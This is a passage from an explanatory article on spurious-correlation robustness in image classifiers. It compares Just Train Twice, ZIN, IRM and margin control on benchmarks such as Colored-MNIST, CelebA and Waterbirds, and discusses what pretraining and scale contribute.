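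Some results on images also support the assumption. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues recovered useful information about objects by retraining the last layer of networks that had seemed to learn only planted noise. But the assumption may not always hold. In Teney and colleagues' collage experiment, networks trained in the ordinary way relied on only one of the four tiles, although the experiment didn't test whether they still contained some information about the other three.

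The choice of images for refitting the last layer also matters. If the network has memorised the minority images, a new last layer can classify them by the memorised detail instead of the core feature. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) therefore trains the feature layers on one part of the data and the last layer on another. This method compared well with Group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text benchmarks, and added only one setting to choose, the size of the split.

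### Can images and labels be enough?

Just Train Twice seems to get information about the groups from images and labels alone. Lin and colleagues prove that no method can do this without a further assumption, and Colored-MNIST is again the example. In the usual version, the digit determines the label, apart from the random flips, and the experimenter then picks a colour to go with the label. In a second version, the colour determines the label, except for flips in 15% of cases, and the experimenter then picks a digit that agrees with the label 75% of the time.

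The training sets of the two versions differ only by chance. In each, digit and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, only the colour matches in 21.25%, only the digit in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. But the digit is the core feature in the first version and the shortcut in the second. Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions, then tested them on images in which the shortcut was mostly reversed.

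| Method | Extra information | Test accuracy, digit intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure trains two models side by side and emphasises images that the more biased one gets wrong. EIIL uses the mistakes of a first model to sort the images into environments, much as Just Train Twice does, and then looks for features that work in all of them. EIIL did well in the first column only because it avoided the cue that the first model preferred. When that cue was the intended one, EIIL did far worse than plain training. IRM did well in both columns because the environments differ between the two versions.

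The general theorem follows from the fact that a joint probability can be split up in any order:

P(core, shortcut, label) = P(shortcut) · P(label | shortcut) · P(core | label, shortcut)

The right-hand side describes a process that picks the ground first, then a label based on the ground, and then an animal to go with both. It produces the same photographs of cows and camels as the ordinary process, but the ground is the direct cause of the label. Lin and colleagues define the intended feature as the direct cause, so the data fit two answers about which feature is intended. The theorem is about the whole distribution of images and labels, so even an unlimited number of further images from the same distribution would not show which answer is right.

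Just Train Twice can work because its assumption that the network learns the wrong cue first is often true of photographs.

Lin and colleagues propose using extra records instead, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns to sort the images into environments from these records, choosing the division that makes unstable features look worst, and trains the classifier against that division. For this to identify the core feature, the records must meet two conditions:

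- once the core feature is known, no division based on the records may add information about the label;
- for every shortcut, some division must change how the shortcut relates to the label.

The first condition explains why a method can't assign images to environments arbitrarily. If it sorted them by label, even the core feature's relationship to the label would appear to change between environments.

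Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on CelebA, this time with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% for both plain training and ZIN with one extra attribute, whether the person looked young. With seven attributes, including eyeglasses and blond hair, ZIN's accuracy rose to 67.3%. IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%. On satellite records of land cover, with Africa held out for testing, plain training scored 58.3% and ZIN scored 66.1% using location. ZIN scored only 62.5% using climate records, which they attribute to violating the first condition, since climate itself helps predict what grows in a place.

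Margin control uses no extra records, but the theorem still applies to it. It relies instead on the assumption that the core feature predicts every training label and the shortcut doesn't. This assumption gives no reason to prefer the intended cue on Colored-MNIST, where neither cue predicts every label, or in the example of red squares and blue circles, where both do.

ZIN has trouble when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, which is the case margin control is designed for. A classifier that uses both that feature and a shortcut can then have zero loss in every environment, so the penalty can't detect the shortcut. Lin and colleagues think such cases are uncommon because labels usually contain some noise, while Puli and colleagues think they are typical of tasks where the answer is visible in the picture. Lin and colleagues seem right about diagnoses taken from radiologists' reports,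 and Puli and colleagues seem right about Waterbirds.

### Group labels in the choice of settings

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose the learning rate, how strongly to apply the method and when to stop training. Liu and colleagues, for example, chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential.

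A comparison by Puli and colleagues shows how much this matters. They tuned margin control and plain training with and without group labels, and also included Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Like Just Train Twice, Correct-n-Contrast starts from a first model's answers, but it then trains images of the same class to have similar features even when the first model treated them differently. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

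| Method | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% |

On CelebA, using group labels to choose the settings improved plain training by 15 points, and Just Train Twice then added far less. When the settings were chosen without those labels, Just Train Twice did worse than plain training. The margin-control losses did better than plain training in both cases.

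The gains for Just Train Twice are much smaller here than in the original paper, partly because plain training already had better settings. The standard deviation for Just Train Twice was at least four points when the groups were known, so the small differences could be due to chance. The method also took about 80 minutes per pass on CelebA, compared with 20 for plain training.

A method that needs group labels only for validation is still useful, since labelling a small validation set takes much less work than labelling the whole training set. But people can only label a shortcut they know about, so the method doesn't help against shortcuts that nobody suspects.

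### Broad pretraining and scale

These remedies may matter less for networks first trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures. Those pictures include cows in barns, on roads and on beaches, so the network may already have good features for the animal before it is trained on a small collection. The evidence partly supports this. With suitable class balancing, larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst groups in LaBonte, Hill and colleagues' experiments, and larger CLIP models depended less on backgrounds.

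More data can also make training less likely to favour memorisation. In the earlier max-margin example, memorising the 100 exceptions added only about a twenty-fifth as much to the squared length of the weights as using the core feature did. With 25 times as many images, there would be 2,500 exceptions. Memorising them would add at least as much to the squared length as using the core feature, so training would no longer favour the shortcut. Larger networks counteract this effect because they have more inputs of their own that they can use to memorise images.

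Pretraining alone has not been enough to prevent reliance on spurious cues on the standard benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, which still did poorly on the worst groups after plain training. That pretraining was narrow by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models. Multimodal models with far broader training got most of the 2025 SpuriVerse questions wrong, but those questions were deliberately chosen to be misleading, so the results aren't comparable with worst-group results on Waterbirds.

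Large collections also introduce new shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues trace some of them to careless web scraping, which can create correlations that don't exist in the world. In a 2026 experiment, Stojnić and colleagues used three equally large web collections, and camera settings still affected some networks more than others, so size can't explain the difference.

Scale therefore doesn't seem to solve most of the problem. It helps most when the additional pictures break up old correlations, as photographs of cows from many countries would, and least when the correlation comes from how people make the images. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, the link between machine and illness will be the same in a million X-rays as in a thousand, and pretraining on web photographs gives a network no information that the link is accidental.
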